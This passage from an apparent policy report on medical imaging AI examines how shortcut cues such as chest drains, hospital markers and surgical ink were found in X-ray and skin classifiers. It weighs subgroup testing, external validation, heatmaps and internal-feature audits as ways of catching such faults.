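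An expert can also look for patterns in a model's mistakes. A radiologist found this model's drain problem by reviewing the collapsed lungs it had missed and noticing that many had no drain. The team then labelled drains in the test images and measured the difference in performance. Reviewing mistakes takes much less labelling, but it depends on the expert spotting the pattern, and a rare subgroup may produce too few mistakes for anyone to notice one.

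The third method is an automatic search, in which a program groups images that produce similar activity inside the network and compares the groups' error rates. In the collapsed-lung cases, 17% of the images in the high-error group showed a drain, compared with 84% in the low-error group. A person still had to look at the groups and recognise what distinguished them. On a collection of bone X-rays, the same program failed to separate the subgroups the researchers already knew about.

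*Slicing Through Bias* (Olesen, Weng and colleagues, 2024) extended this kind of search and used it to investigate why models for detecting collapsed lungs performed differently on men and women. Earlier researchers had looked for a biological reason, such as breast shadows on the X-ray. The search pointed to chest drains, which were not equally common in the two sexes. When the researchers balanced the test set for drains, the difference between the sexes was no longer statistically significant. Subgroup testing by sex had therefore detected the performance gap without identifying the shortcut behind it. The researchers note that other illnesses could also explain part of the gap.

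The search also identified a possible shortcut that nobody had proposed, the wires of a heart monitor, for detecting atelectasis, in which part of the lung fails to inflate. Among patients without atelectasis, wires appeared in 95% of the images sampled from the group with the worst results and 10% of those from the group with the best, as one would expect if wires raised the score. The researchers did not remove the wires to check.

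*Revealing Hidden Failure Modes in Chest X-ray Classification via Spectral Domain Analysis* (2026) points out that such searches, which group images by a network's internal activity, may not separate them by subtle differences in how the hospital took them, because training encourages the network to discard variation that doesn't help its predictions. This should matter less for shortcuts, because a cue that drives the predictions must leave some trace in that activity. These searches go a little beyond performance testing because they require access to the network's internal activity, though only to observe it.

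### What testing at other hospitals adds

External validation can expose a shortcut that works only at the hospitals that supplied the training data. The classic demonstration is *Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia* (Zech, Badgeley and colleagues, 2018), which used 158,323 chest X-rays from the NIH, Mount Sinai Hospital in New York and a network of hospitals in Indiana. Pneumonia appeared in 34.2% of the Mount Sinai images but about 1% of the others.

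A network trained on NIH and Mount Sinai images together reached an AUC of 0.931 on new images from the same two sources, but 0.815 on images from Indiana. When the two training hospitals were tested separately, its AUC was 0.805 for Mount Sinai and 0.733 for the NIH, both far below the combined figure. The network apparently gained much of its advantage by giving Mount Sinai images higher scores. Ranking patients by hospital alone gave an AUC of 0.861. A network trained to recognise the hospital was right more than 99.9% of the time on images from these two sources. One clue was the metal marker that technicians place in the corner of the image to show left and right.

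Zech and colleagues tested this explanation by choosing training patients so that only the difference in pneumonia rates between the hospitals changed. When the rates were equal, the model's AUC was 0.739 on images from the training hospitals and 0.732 on images from Indiana. When nearly all the pneumonia cases came from Mount Sinai, the AUC rose to 0.899 on images from the training hospitals but fell to 0.641 on those from Indiana. A maker that tested the model only on images from the training hospitals would have thought it had improved.

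The Indiana results are imprecise because only 39 patients there had pneumonia. Networks trained at a single hospital did not perform significantly worse in Indiana than at that hospital. The experiment with altered pneumonia rates is stronger evidence because it changed the suspected cause directly.

However, external validation is much worse at catching models that rely on chest drains. Doctors everywhere treat collapsed lungs with drains, so the cue works at the new hospital too. Zech and colleagues warned that models using such cues "may even generalize well" and still have little clinical value. According to the public summaries for qXR-PTX-PE and SmartChest, both were tested on images from different sites than the training images. This protects well against a shortcut like the metal marker but provides little reassurance about drains.

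### Beer, beans and knee X-rays

A study of knee X-rays showed that networks can find predictive cues even when the image contains no sensible answer. Dartmouth Health's *AI thought X-rays of your knees show if you drink beer* describes how Peter Schilling, Brandon Hill and Frances Koback trained networks to predict whether patients avoided beer or refried beans. They used more than 25,000 images, according to Popular Science's *AI thought knee X-rays could tell if you drink beer*. The AUCs, reported in Health Imaging's *How AI 'cheating' could impact algorithm reliability*, were modest but clearly better than guessing, at 0.73 for beer and 0.63 for beans.

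The networks seem to have used signs of the X-ray equipment and the clinic. If people who attend different clinics have different diets, recognising the clinic helps to predict the diet. A network that did this would score well on an ordinary test, because the test images have the same link between clinic and diet.

When the researchers tried to remove the influence of the equipment and the clinic, the networks picked up other patterns, and performance fell only a little. A maker that tests for one shortcut and trains it away may therefore end up with another it hasn't tested for. The networks could also learn to predict the year of an X-ray from details people don't readily notice. The researchers cautioned that a network's ability to learn such a cue doesn't prove that it uses the cue in another task. The beer and beans tasks were also extreme, because the knee offered no legitimate feature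 to learn. A network trained to detect a collapsed lung has one, because the collapse is visible on many X-rays.

The images came from the Osteoarthritis Initiative, a long-running research project whose data many developers also use for models of how arthritis progresses. *Promises and limitations of deep learning for predicting knee osteoarthritis progression*, a review of such models, found that only nine studies, or 27%, tested them on independent data. Five studies described their validation as external but used data held back from one of the project's own clinics, which followed the same imaging protocol as the others. A regulator that doesn't ask where the images in an "external" test came from could be relying on little more than another internal test.

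### How makers tested the products on the market

Public records suggest that makers of cleared devices seldom do much testing beyond stored images. Sivakumar, Lue and Kundu (2025), in *FDA Approval of Artificial Intelligence and Machine Learning Devices in Radiology*, reviewed the public documents for 717 radiology devices that the FDA had authorised by June 2024. Of these devices, 208 (29%) had some form of clinical testing, 56 (8%) were tested with a person using the software, and only 33 (5%) had undergone prospective testing, in which researchers plan the study before collecting the cases.

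*Generalizability of FDA-Approved AI-Enabled Medical Devices for Clinical Use* (Windecker, Baj and colleagues, 2025) covered 903 AI devices of all kinds, about three-quarters of them for radiology. Of these, 505 (56%) had a clinical performance study. This is nearly twice the share Sivakumar and colleagues found, probably in part because the two teams defined clinical testing differently. Of the 505 studies, 28.7% gave information on subgroups by sex and 23.2% by age.

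Both teams used what the FDA publishes rather than the confidential files, so these percentages are better evidence of what doctors and hospitals can check than of what FDA reviewers saw. Sivakumar and colleagues acknowledge that the summaries vary in completeness and may under-report testing.

Published research doesn't fill the gap. Walston and colleagues found 545 studies that tested commercial radiology products, and only 77 reported both the number of patients and the results for each demographic subgroup. Studies paid for by manufacturers were about as likely as others to report subgroup results. The review didn't cover unpublished tests in regulatory files, and it looked only at sex, age and race or ethnicity, so a study could be among the 77 without mentioning drains or scanners. Vásquez-Venegas, Wu and colleagues found the same weakness in academic work on new models. They concluded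 in *Detecting and Mitigating the Clever Hans Effect in Medical Imaging* that most current studies neither test for shortcuts nor report on them.

*1,357 AI medical devices cleared, 3 actually tested on patient outcomes* (Abulibdeh, Cajas Ordóñez and colleagues, 2026) linked 34 of the 1,357 AI devices the FDA had authorised by 5 December 2025 to registered trials. Only three of those trials had a main outcome that mattered directly to patients, such as survival or serious illness. The researchers searched public registries but did not look systematically for unregistered studies, and they could not access some FDA summaries. They also did not compare these devices with ones that don't use AI, so the count can't show that AI devices are tested less than others.

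An outcome trial might not reveal a shortcut either. Triage software leaves every X-ray in the queue for a radiologist, so missing a collapsed lung would usually delay the diagnosis, and only a few delays would lead to death or serious injury. A trial large enough to detect the difference in deaths and injuries would cost far more than checking a few hundred X-rays for chest drains.

### How much would better testing have caught?

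Testing exposed the best-documented failures, but only after the products were on sale. Photographs of the same moles with and without ink revealed the skin classifier's problem, and a study that sorted results by whether a drain was present raised the concern about the Annalise product. Neither study needed access to the networks' internals. The makers could have run similar tests before applying to market the products, and a regulator could have asked for them.

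The research cases also support more detailed testing. Reporting each hospital's results separately would have cast doubt on the pneumonia model before anyone tried it in Indiana. Finding the drain problem required a radiologist to review the model's errors and then label the test images, which is much less work than relabelling a training set. A regulator could require both steps without first deciding what counts as an explanation.

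Makers can also test a suspected cue by editing images. *RoentMod* presents a tool for modifying chest X-rays and lists image editing among the main ways to look for shortcuts. A maker could add a drain to an X-ray, leave the lungs unchanged, and measure how much the score changes. Because the maker compares each X-ray with its own edited version, this test needs fewer patients from rare subgroups than ordinary subgroup testing does. The edit must look realistic and change nothing else, or the network may react to traces of the editing.

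Each of these tests works only if someone suspects the right cue, or recognises it when a search turns it up. Drains, ink and monitor wires are visible to a person who looks for them. Olesen and colleagues warn that other cues may not be, and the fact that the knee networks could recognise the year an X-ray was taken suggests they are right. The known cases are also a biased sample, since most were found when somebody tested for a cue or noticed a pattern in the errors. They show that better testing would have prevented several failures, but a regulator can't use them to estimate how many shortcuts such testing would still miss.

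## Would heatmaps have caught these failures?

Heatmaps can often confirm a visible shortcut that someone already suspects, such as ink on the skin. They are much less reliable at revealing one that nobody has thought of, and they can hardly show a cue spread over the whole image. In a large randomised study, they did little to stop clinicians from following a biased model.

### How software computes a heatmap

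The simplest heatmap, as Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018), in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, define it, comes from the gradient of the model's score. If S(x) is the score for an image x, and xᵢ is the brightness of pixel i, the map's value at that pixel is

Eᵢ(x) = ∂S(x) / ∂xᵢ

A pixel's gradient is the rate at which the score changes as that pixel gets slightly brighter and all the others stay the same. If brightening a pixel by 0.01 raises the score by 0.02, its gradient is 2, and the software colours the pixel strongly. If the same change raises the score by only 0.0001, the gradient is 0.01, and the pixel stays almost blank.

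Gradients only show how the score responds to tiny changes in the image, which can be misleading. Suppose a chest drain has already pushed the score close to its maximum. Making the drain a little fainter barely changes the score, so the drain is almost blank on the heatmap, even though removing it would lower the score a lot. Integrated Gradients addresses this by fading the image in from a blank one and averaging the gradients along the way. SmoothGrad averages the maps from many copies of the image, each with different random noise. Grad-CAM, a common choice in medical imaging, uses the gradients at the network's last grid of internal features. This grid is much coarser than the image, so the heatmap shows soft blobs.

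Masking methods cover one patch of the image at a time and record how far the score falls, without using gradients. This is closer to an experiment, but covering a patch also makes the picture unnatural, which may itself change the score.

### What a map leaves out

A heatmap marks a place but doesn't identify what the network uses there. University of Michigan's *Clinicians could be fooled by biased AI, despite explanations* shows an X-ray map from a model that researchers had trained to recognise old age and then presented as a pneumonia detector. The map highlights the bones, because bone density is a clue to age. A viewer could see that the model was using something outside the lungs, but a model that relied on the patient's posture might produce a similar map.

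Some cues are spread across the whole image. *Training certified detectives to track down the intrinsic shortcuts in COVID-19 chest x-ray data sets* describes networks that each look for one simple property of an image. It reports that in COVIDx, a public collection of chest X-rays, sharpness and contrast differed between patients with and without COVID-19. Three collections curated by medical professionals had no such difference. If a model used sharpness, the evidence would lie in every edge in the picture. Its heatmap might highlight the lungs because they contain a lot of fine detail, and a reviewer would find that reassuring. Scanner texture poses the same problem.

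### The COVID-19 audit

The best evidence in favour of heatmaps comes from *AI for radiographic COVID-19 detection selects shortcuts over signal* (DeGrave, Janizek and Lee, 2020). Early in the pandemic, many researchers trained COVID-19 detectors on positive X-rays from one source and negative X-rays from another, so any difference between the sources predicted the diagnosis perfectly. DeGrave and colleagues rebuilt such a model using 408 positive images, mostly from figures in scientific papers, and more than 112,000 negative images from a US hospital.

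The model did well on new images from the same sources but lost half of its predictive performance on X-rays from Spain. A model trained on the Spanish images, which all came from one region, also did badly on images from elsewhere. These tests revealed a problem but not its cause.

Heatmaps suggested some causes. They sometimes highlighted the lungs, but also the left and right markers, the edges of the image, and the diaphragm. The researchers then trained a second kind of network to alter negative X-rays until they resembled positive ones, and the reverse. This network changed the cloudiness of the lungs, as a radiologist would expect, but it often added or removed markers too. *Reconstruction of Patient-Specific Confounders in AI-based Radiologic Image Interpretation using Generative Pretraining* (2023) also uses generated images to look for confounders, such as a catheter that appears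 when the software generates an image of pneumonia.

DeGrave and colleagues confirmed their suspicions by editing the images. When they swapped the markers between a positive and a negative X-ray, the model's odds of COVID-19 rose about a million-fold for the negative patient and fell about 280-fold for the positive one. Moving a patient's shoulders to the top of the picture, where they tended to be in the positive images, multiplied the odds by about 700. Swapping or moving random patches of the same size had much less effect.

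The explanations also revealed a shortcut that external testing would have missed, because both collections had some of the same differences in how patients were positioned. DeGrave and colleagues concluded that explainable AI should be a prerequisite for clinical use. Their audit better supports requiring explanations combined with external data and experiments than requiring heatmaps alone. They also had good reason to suspect shortcuts before making any maps, because they knew how the training data had been assembled and that earlier models had exploited text on X-rays.

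### Do the maps depend on the model at all?

A heatmap can look convincing without containing much information about the network. In their 2018 study, Adebayo and colleagues gradually replaced a trained network's parameters with random numbers, starting with the layer nearest the output. This destroyed everything the network had learned, so a useful map should have changed completely. Maps from plain gradients and Grad-CAM did change, but Guided Backpropagation and Guided Grad-CAM produced nearly the same picture throughout. With Integrated Gradients, the outline of a bird was still visible after the researchers randomised several blocks of layers, although the positive and negative values no longer matched the original.

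They also trained networks on randomly shuffled labels, so the networks could only memorize the training images. Some of the resulting maps still looked plausible, seemingly because several methods mostly trace the edges in a picture. A simple edge detector, which involves no trained model, produces similar results.

*Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021) questions whether the test was fair to every method. When an image contains only one object, a good map and a bad one will both outline it. The researchers therefore used images with several objects, only one of which determined the label. Guided Backpropagation then passed, highlighting the object that mattered. The result weakens the case against that method but not the principle that a map should depend on the model.

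### Do the maps mark the disease?

Radiology researchers have mostly tested whether heatmaps coincide with the abnormality. *Assessing the (Un)Trustworthiness of Saliency Maps for Localizing Abnormalities in Medical Imaging* (Arun, Gaw and colleagues, 2020) compared heatmaps from eight methods with experts' outlines of collapsed lungs. The score runs from 0 to 1 and is high only when a map covers most of the right area and little else. The eight methods scored between 0.024 and 0.224, while a network trained to draw the outline scored 0.404. The researchers also averaged all the outlines in their development data into a single picture and used it for every patient. It scored 0.142, and only one method, XRAI, did significantly better. But XRAI failed their version of the test with random parameters.

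Three-dimensional scans give similar results. In *Medical slice transformer for improved diagnosis and explainability on 3D medical images*, a radiologist rated 150 Grad-CAM maps without knowing which method had produced them. Only 37 highlighted a slice that contained the lesion, and none pointed to the lesion's core. The researchers report better maps from their own model, which uses a newer type of network.

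These scores are hard to interpret as tests of shortcut detection, because a low score can mean either that the map is inaccurate or that the model relies on a shortcut. If a model relies on a drain, for example, an accurate map will highlight the drain and score badly against an outline of the collapsed lung.

Networks trained to find devices provide a clearer test, because the device is the correct answer and the heatmap should highlight it. On X-rays from the CheXpert collection, one such model detected support devices, a category that includes tubes and pacemakers, with an AUC of 0.969. The hottest point on its Grad-CAM map fell on the device in only 36% of cases. Grad-CAM did worst on small findings and complicated shapes, so a reviewer who used it to check whether a collapsed-lung detector relied on thin drains could easily miss them.

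### Confirming a cue that someone suspects

Sun, Koch and Baumgartner (2023), in *Right for the Wrong Reason*, planted three kinds of cue in chest X-rays: a hospital tag in the corner, bright vertical lines, and a slanting obstruction across the bottom. They added one of these to between 20% and 100% of the training images that showed an enlarged heart, and to the same share of such images in the test set. As the cue became more common, the networks' AUC rose, reaching almost 1 when every positive image contained it.

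The researchers then measured how much of the cue fell within the hottest tenth of each map, using only images where the cue had changed the network's answer. SHAP, which estimates how much each region contributes to the score, marked the tag very well but the lines poorly. Gradient-based methods did badly overall. Guided Backpropagation marked the cue about equally whether or not the network had learned to use it. Attri-Net, an inherently interpretable model, had the best balance and was the only one to show the bright lines in a form people could easily understand.

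This measure requires knowing where the cue is, so it shows how well a method can confirm a suspicion. Similarly, heatmaps in the skin-cancer study highlighted the surgical ink, but Winkler and colleagues had already set out to test the ink's effect.

### Finding a cue that nobody suspects

Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022) examined the harder task in *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*. They added a hospital tag, a striped pattern or a blurred background to images of hands, knees and dogs. In the hand X-rays, for example, the tag marked children who had not reached puberty. They called a network faulty if adding the cue to other images changed its answer to the matching category more than 85% of the time, and normal if it did so less than 10% of the time.

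They tested four gradient-based methods and scored the similarity between maps from 0 to 1. On hand X-rays with the tag, the faulty network's maps were fairly close to an ideal map that marked only the tag, scoring 0.65 to 0.81. But the normal network's maps also scored 0.46 to 0.61, although that network ignored the tag. Heat on a chest drain would therefore be a reason to investigate, for instance by editing the drain out of the image, but it would not prove that the model relied on the drain.

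An examiner who doesn't suspect the tag may look only at untagged X-rays. Three of the four methods gave noticeably different maps for the faulty and normal networks on these X-rays, with similarity scores of 0.35 to 0.39. But in practice the examiner has no normal copy of the product for comparison, and a map can't mark a tag that isn't in the picture. None of the four methods reliably exposed the blur, even when the researchers knew it was there.

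The team also asked 200 people, about half of whom had trained a machine-learning model, whether they would recommend a dog-breed classifier, on a scale from 1 ("definitely not") to 5 ("definitely"). People who saw no explanation gave the faulty model a median of 4. Those who saw SmoothGrad heatmaps gave it 3, whether or not the researchers had warned them about possible shortcuts. The heatmaps made people more doubtful but did not lead them to reject the model. The only group to reject it, with a median of 2, had received a warning and used TCAV, which measures how strongly the output depends on a concept that the user names. Judging a dog-breed classifier is very different from judging a medical one, and a regulator's specialists might do better, but they would still have to think of the right concept to test.

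*Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)* (2022) found that explanations often contain substantial information about a network's reliance on a planted cue, but in forms that people can't see. If that is right, software that analyses many heatmaps together might find shortcuts that a person looking at them one by one would miss.

### Newer methods that compare many maps

Achara, Triantafillou and colleagues (2025), in *Localising Shortcut Learning in Pixel Space via Ordinal Scoring Correlations*, developed an automated comparison called OSCAR. To check a collapsed-lung detector for drains, a maker would train two more networks. One would detect collapsed lungs using a training set in which drains were equally common among patients with and without the condition, and the other would detect drains. OSCAR divides the X-rays into regions and ranks the regions by their average heat for each network.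 It then calculates

ρ = corr(r_product, r_drain)

where each r is what remains of that network's ranking after subtracting the part that the balanced network's ranking predicts. A high ρ means that the product and the drain detector depend on similar regions for reasons that the disease doesn't explain.

The researchers tested OSCAR on chest X-rays and brain scans, with the patient's sex as the suspected shortcut. People can't reliably see the features that networks use to recognise sex in these images, so looking at individual maps would help little. OSCAR's correlations changed with the strength of the link between sex and diagnosis in the training data. But this evidence is still a correlation, and somebody must choose a shortcut to test for and have records of it.

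OSCAR also combines the maps from a whole collection, which can hide a cue that affects only some patients. In *Discovery and Spatial Characterisation of Multiple Shortcut Groups*, Achara, Manickam and colleagues (2026) therefore sort the images into groups with similar patterns of heat. The groups had different error rates in five collections, including chest X-rays and skin photographs, so an auditor could start with the images the model is most likely to get wrong. When the researchers suppressed the regions that their maps linked to the proper task, accuracy fell substantially. This version still requires an auditor to name a suspected shortcut.

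A later paper, *Attri-Net* (2024), comes closer to revealing an unsuspected cue. It describes a model that can produce one summary picture of the evidence it uses for each disease. The researchers trained a version on X-rays after adding the text "CXR-ROOM1" to images of enlarged hearts. The text was clearly visible in the summary picture for that disease, so a reviewer could have found it without choosing the right X-ray or knowing about the tag. But the text always looked the same, whereas drains vary in shape and position and would probably be much fainter in such a summary. A maker would also have to build its product to produce these pictures from the start.

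### Do heatmaps help clinicians notice a biased model?

One reason to show clinicians a heatmap is that they can reject an output that relies on the wrong part of the image. *The impact of AI feedback on the accuracy of diagnosis* gives this reason for including heatmaps in a study of limb X-rays. In a randomised study published in *JAMA* in 2023, Sarah Jabbour and colleagues tested the idea with 457 hospital doctors, nurse practitioners and physician assistants in 13 US states.

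The participants read descriptions of patients with acute respiratory failure, including their chest X-rays, and judged whether the cause was pneumonia, heart failure or chronic lung disease. Without AI, they were right 73.0% of the time. Each participant then saw three cases with predictions from a standard model and three with predictions from a deliberately biased one, such as the model that gave high pneumonia scores to patients aged 80 or over. The researchers randomly assigned 226 participants to see heatmaps with the predictions and 231 to see the predictions alone.

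| Model | Change in accuracy without heatmaps (95% confidence interval) | Change in accuracy with heatmaps (95% confidence interval) |
|---|---|---|
| Standard | +2.9 points (0.5 to 5.2) | +4.4 points (2.0 to 6.9) |
| Biased | −11.3 points (−15.5 to −7.2) | −9.1 points (−13.2 to −4.9) |

With the biased model, the heatmaps recovered only about two of the eleven lost percentage points. The confidence interval for that benefit runs from −2.7 to 7.2 points, so a moderate improvement is possible, but the study provides no good evidence of one. According to the University of Michigan, the heatmaps clearly highlighted irrelevant features such as low bone density, but some clinicians still diagnosed pneumonia in a patient who didn't have it.

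Few studies have examined this question in practice. *Responsible artificial intelligence in medical imaging*, a 2026 systematic review, found that explainability dominated the research it covered, while there were few studies of clinical trust. It recommends treating heatmaps as support for a decision, not as proof that a model is safe.

Jabbour and colleagues tested busy generalists who saw the biased model's heatmaps for only three patients. A regulator's reviewer could examine hundreds of heatmaps from the same product and would be more likely to notice that they repeatedly highlighted the bones.

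## Would evidence from inside the model have caught these failures?

An examiner who studied the skin-cancer classifier's internal features would probably have found one that responded to surgical ink, if some of the examiner's photographs showed ink. Nobody appears to have published such a study of a marketed product that failed, so the evidence comes mainly from research models. Researchers have often found components in those models that respond to the wrong cues, but they have had much more trouble showing that a particular component drives the diagnosis.

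### How a maker would build the file

Suppose FotoFinder had to prepare a mechanistic explanation of Moleanalyzer-Pro, its skin classifier, before selling it. Its engineers would run several thousand photographs through the network and record the activity at one of the later layers. Each photograph would produce a list of numbers, x, with one for each neuron in the layer. Interpreting the neurons one by one often fails, because networks seem to store more features than they have neurons, and a single neuron can respond to several unrelated things.

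The engineers would therefore train a sparse autoencoder, which converts x into a much longer list of feature strengths, f₁ to fₘ, nearly all of them zero, and then tries to rebuild x from that list. *Which Sparse Autoencoder Features Are Real?* (2025) gives the usual objective, which is to minimise the average, over all the photographs, of

‖x − x̂‖² + λ(|f₁| + |f₂| + … + |fₘ|)

Here x̂ is the rebuilt activity and λ sets the size of the penalty for using features. The left-hand term penalises rebuilding errors, and the right-hand term penalises each active feature in proportion to its strength. If λ is 0.1, a feature with a strength of 2 adds a penalty of 0.2, so it is worth using on a photograph only if it reduces the error term by more than that. Some versions drop this penalty and allow a fixed number of active features per image.

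This step assumes that ink appears in the photographs and that the autoencoder gives it a feature of its own. The autoencoder is trained to reconstruct the model's activity accurately, regardless of how that activity affects the diagnosis, so it could miss a faint pattern that strongly influences the score. *Sparse Autoencoders for Interpretable Medical Image Representation Learning* (Wesp, Holland and colleagues, 2026) reports autoencoders that captured up to 94.1% of the variation in a medical image model's output. Just ten features recovered up to 87.8% of the performance on later tasks. Those are good results, but the variation the autoencoders missed could include a shortcut that matters for a small group of patients.

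The engineers would then label each feature by looking at the photographs that activate it most. In an invented example, 18 of the top 20 photographs for feature 212 show purple marks on the skin, so a person or a language model might label it "surgical ink". The label is only a hypothesis, because the moles doctors mark for removal may also share irregular borders or a dark colour, and the feature could be responding to those instead.

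*Glyph* (Holland, Kumar and colleagues, 2026), a system for extracting features from hospital data, tests its labels on new cases. A language model receives 20 cases that activate a feature and 20 that don't, shuffled together, and sorts them using only the label. A label that passes fits the cases well, though another description might fit equally well. For feature 212, the engineers could add ink to photographs of unmarked skin and check whether the feature responds.

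To find out which features drive the output, the engineers could estimate each one's contribution to the melanoma score S:

contribution of feature i ≈ fᵢ × ∂S/∂fᵢ

Suppose that on one image of a harmless mole with ink beside it, feature 212 has a strength of 3 and a gradient of 0.08. Multiplying the two gives an estimated contribution of 0.24. A simple heatmap uses a similar calculation with pixels instead of features, and both methods are equally unreliable when the score is already near its maximum.

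Ablation replaces the estimate with an experiment. The engineers subtract the feature's pattern of activity, dᵢ, and let the rest of the network run as usual:

x′ = x − fᵢdᵢ

If the mole's score falls from 0.70 to 0.48 and the threshold for an alarm is 0.50, removing the feature has cancelled a false alarm. One mole proves little, but the engineers could repeat the experiment on the photographs that Winkler and colleagues took of the same moles with and without ink. In that study, ink raised the number of false alarms from 17 to 58 among 107 harmless moles. If F false alarms remain on the inked photographs after the ablation, the share of the ink's effect that the feature accounts for is

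(58 − F) ÷ (58 − 17)

If 20 false alarms remained after the ablation, the feature would account for 93% of the effect. If 40 remained, it would account for only 44%, and the engineers would have to look for other features that represent the ink. They would also need to check that the ablation hardly changes the results on unmarked skin, that the classifier still detects melanomas, and that removing other features of similar strength doesn't have the same effect.

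Ablation relies on the rest of the network being able to process the altered activity normally. Kowalska and Kwaśnicka warn that setting a component to zero can itself introduce disruptions, and some researchers replace it with its average value instead. Zero is safer for a sparse feature because the feature is inactive on most images.

A harder problem is that information erased from one part of a model may survive elsewhere. In *Shaping & Monitoring Models through their Internal Representations*, Fel, Kowal and colleagues (2026) trained a bird classifier while erasing the simple signal that distinguished land from water backgrounds at its ninth layer. Simple detectors could no longer detect the background at that layer, but a more flexible detector still could, and the simple ones worked again within two layers.

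The file will expose the ink only if every step succeeds. If finding, labelling, tracing and ablating each worked 80% of the time, independently, the whole process would work about 41% of the time. These odds are invented, but they show how quickly moderate doubts about each step compound.

The ablation also relies on the pairs of photographs that exposed the fault without any access to the network, so it helps to explain the failure but isn't needed to detect it. An internal examination would have been most useful earlier, at the labelling step. An engineer who had never thought about ink might have noticed it in the photographs for feature 212, and then photographed moles with and without ink.

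### An audit of a melanoma classifier

The closest published parallel is an audit of a research model in Dreyer, Berend and colleagues (2025), *Mechanistic understanding and validation of large AI models with SemanticLens*. The model sorted magnified photographs of skin into melanomas and other conditions. Their method, SemanticLens, collects the image patches that most activate each neuron. A second model, trained on both pictures and text, then places these patches on a map of meanings, which an auditor can search by typing a word such as "ruler". Dreyer and colleagues examined ordinary neurons in this audit, although the method also works with features from a sparse autoencoder.

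The audit began with a list of signs that dermatologists use, such as a ragged border or a blue-white veil, and a list of cues that earlier research had reported as misleading: hair, plasters, reddened skin, rulers, dark corners and skin markings. It found neurons for several legitimate signs, but also neurons that responded to a measuring scale, a blue plaster and red skin. Plasters and red skin counted strongly towards a verdict of "not melanoma", and scales counted slightly more towards melanoma.

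The researchers then tried two repairs. In the first, they switched off 40 of the 512 neurons in the layer before the output, choosing those they had linked to the misleading cues. In the second, they removed the affected photographs from the training data, randomly added plasters, rulers and red tints to training images, and retrained the model. Both repairs slightly improved accuracy on clean photographs; for melanomas it rose from 71.4% to 72.8%.

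However, switching off the neurons barely reduced the model's sensitivity to the cues. When the researchers added a red tint to photographs of other conditions, the altered model's accuracy still fell by more than 20 percentage points. Only retraining greatly reduced the problem. Other neurons may also have carried the cues, or a red tint may disturb the legitimate colour features too. Either way, the audit had found real warning signs, but the 40 neurons did not account for most of the behaviour. If a maker had filed the list of neurons and claimed that removing them fixed the fault, a test with tinted photographs would have shown that the claim was wrong.

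### A component that reads text on chest X-rays

Finding a component that responds to the wrong cue doesn't prove that the cue affects the diagnosis. In *Spurious Attention Heads in Vision Transformers*, Muhumuza and Kalenzi (2026) examined a vision transformer, a network that divides an image into patches. Components called attention heads determine which patches it draws information from. One of the network's 144 heads stood out because it concentrated on very small areas. On 123 of 200 chest X-rays, it gave the top left corner, where hospitals often print text, at least twice as much attention as the centre.

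The researchers used software to paint over the text with realistic background. In the 123 affected X-rays, the head's attention to the lungs rose by a factor of 1.52 on average, while in the others it hardly changed. This is good evidence that the text draws the head's attention. But the network was trained only on everyday photographs, so the head can't have started as a shortcut for diagnosis. It may simply respond to sharp contrast.

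Muhumuza and Kalenzi next removed the same head from a network that other developers had adapted to diagnose chest X-rays. This changed the diagnosis in 10 of the 200 images. The rate was similar for images where the head had focused on the corner (4.9%) and images where it had not (5.2%). Removing the three most focused heads together changed the diagnosis in 9.8% and 11.7% of these images, respectively. Neither difference was statistically significant.

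The paper concludes that the network must store the text in many places, so removing a few heads isn't enough, and that an internal audit can find a danger that tests of the output miss. The results fit equally well with a simpler explanation, that the network reads the text but hardly uses it for the diagnosis. Painting over the text and recording whether the diagnosis changes would help distinguish the two explanations, but the paper reports only how painting over it affected the head's attention. A regulator might reject a sound product by accepting the finding as proof of a shortcut, or clear a faulty one by accepting the ablation as proof of safety.

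### Chest drains inside an X-ray model

Fel and colleagues come closest to testing the chest-drain problem. They built a training set of 1,152 X-rays in which every patient with a collapsed lung had a drain and no other patient did, so detecting drains was enough to classify every training image correctly. They then trained a classifier on this set, using features from an existing X-ray model, and tested it on 100 patients, 25 for each combination of collapsed lung and drain. Its accuracy in the worst-performing group was 33.3%, compared with 56.0% for a classifier trained on balanced data.

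A language model then picked out the suspect features. In one version, the researchers asked it whether a feature marked a tube, drain, catheter or line. In the other, they asked more generally about cues that are not evidence of a collapsed lung. With the general instructions, the language model still picked out drains, along with heart-monitor leads, printed text and image borders. When the researchers trained the classifier to rely less on the suspect features, its accuracy in the worst group matched or exceeded the balanced classifier's in several versions of the experiment.

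This is encouraging, because a reviewer who had asked only for "cues that aren't the disease" would have seen drains near the top of the list. But the experiment had advantages that a reviewer might lack. The researchers had planted the shortcut and made it as strong as possible. The general instructions mentioned medical equipment. The researchers measured the suspect features on X-rays from a set they had balanced using drain labels, and they used drain labels again to choose the best settings. The groups were also small, with only 25 patients in each, so a single patient changes a group's accuracy by four percentage points.

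### Has anyone found a cue they weren't looking for?

The argument for internal audits is strongest if they can reveal cues that nobody has named, since ordinary tests can handle cues that are already known. *Position* (2025), an opinion paper, argues that sparse autoencoders are well suited to discovering unknown concepts. Many methods for correcting shortcuts can't do this. *MIMM-X* (2025), for example, describes a way to stop medical image models from relying on cues such as a patient's sex, but leaves the discovery of unknown cues to future work.

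In an early success in 2019, Sebastian Lapuschkin and colleagues had a computer sort an image classifier's heatmaps into groups with similar patterns. In one group of horse pictures, the heat was in a lower corner, where about a fifth of the collection's horse pictures had a photographer's tag. The computer found this pattern without anyone telling it to look for tags. The researchers then confirmed that the classifier used the tag by pasting it onto a picture of a car, which the classifier labeled a horse.

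Dreyer and colleagues found that a network that sorts everyday pictures relied on unexpected cues. To study how it recognised an ox, they compared its neurons with a list of likely concepts, then inspected by hand the important neurons that matched nothing on the list. These responded to Indian people, palm trees and watermarks, all of which often appeared in the ox pictures. They then generated pictures of an Indian person pulling a cart under palm trees, with no ox. The network ranked "ox" among its five most likely answers for more than half of these pictures. The researchers also checked 26 other categories and found that the network used irrelevant or background cues in every one.

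A skin-cancer audit from 2023 is more relevant to medicine. DeGrave, who had led the COVID-19 audit, and others examined five skin classifiers, including two publicly available phone apps. They trained a network to alter photographs until a classifier changed its answer, and dermatologists then described what had changed. Stanford's institute for human-centred AI reports that the classifiers used many of the signs dermatologists use, including darker pigment and blue-white veils. The classifiers also responded to the amount of hair on the surrounding skin. The dermatologists noted changes in the texture of that skin and in the photograph's colour balance too, and some of the cues they identified had not appeared in the literature before.

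This method studies how the output responds to altered images. It isn't a mechanistic explanation, because it doesn't identify the internal features responsible. But it did what a regulator would want from one, since medical experts found questionable cues without a list of what to look for. A maker could run it before applying for clearance. However, the network that generates the images may fail to draw some cues, and it may change several things at once.

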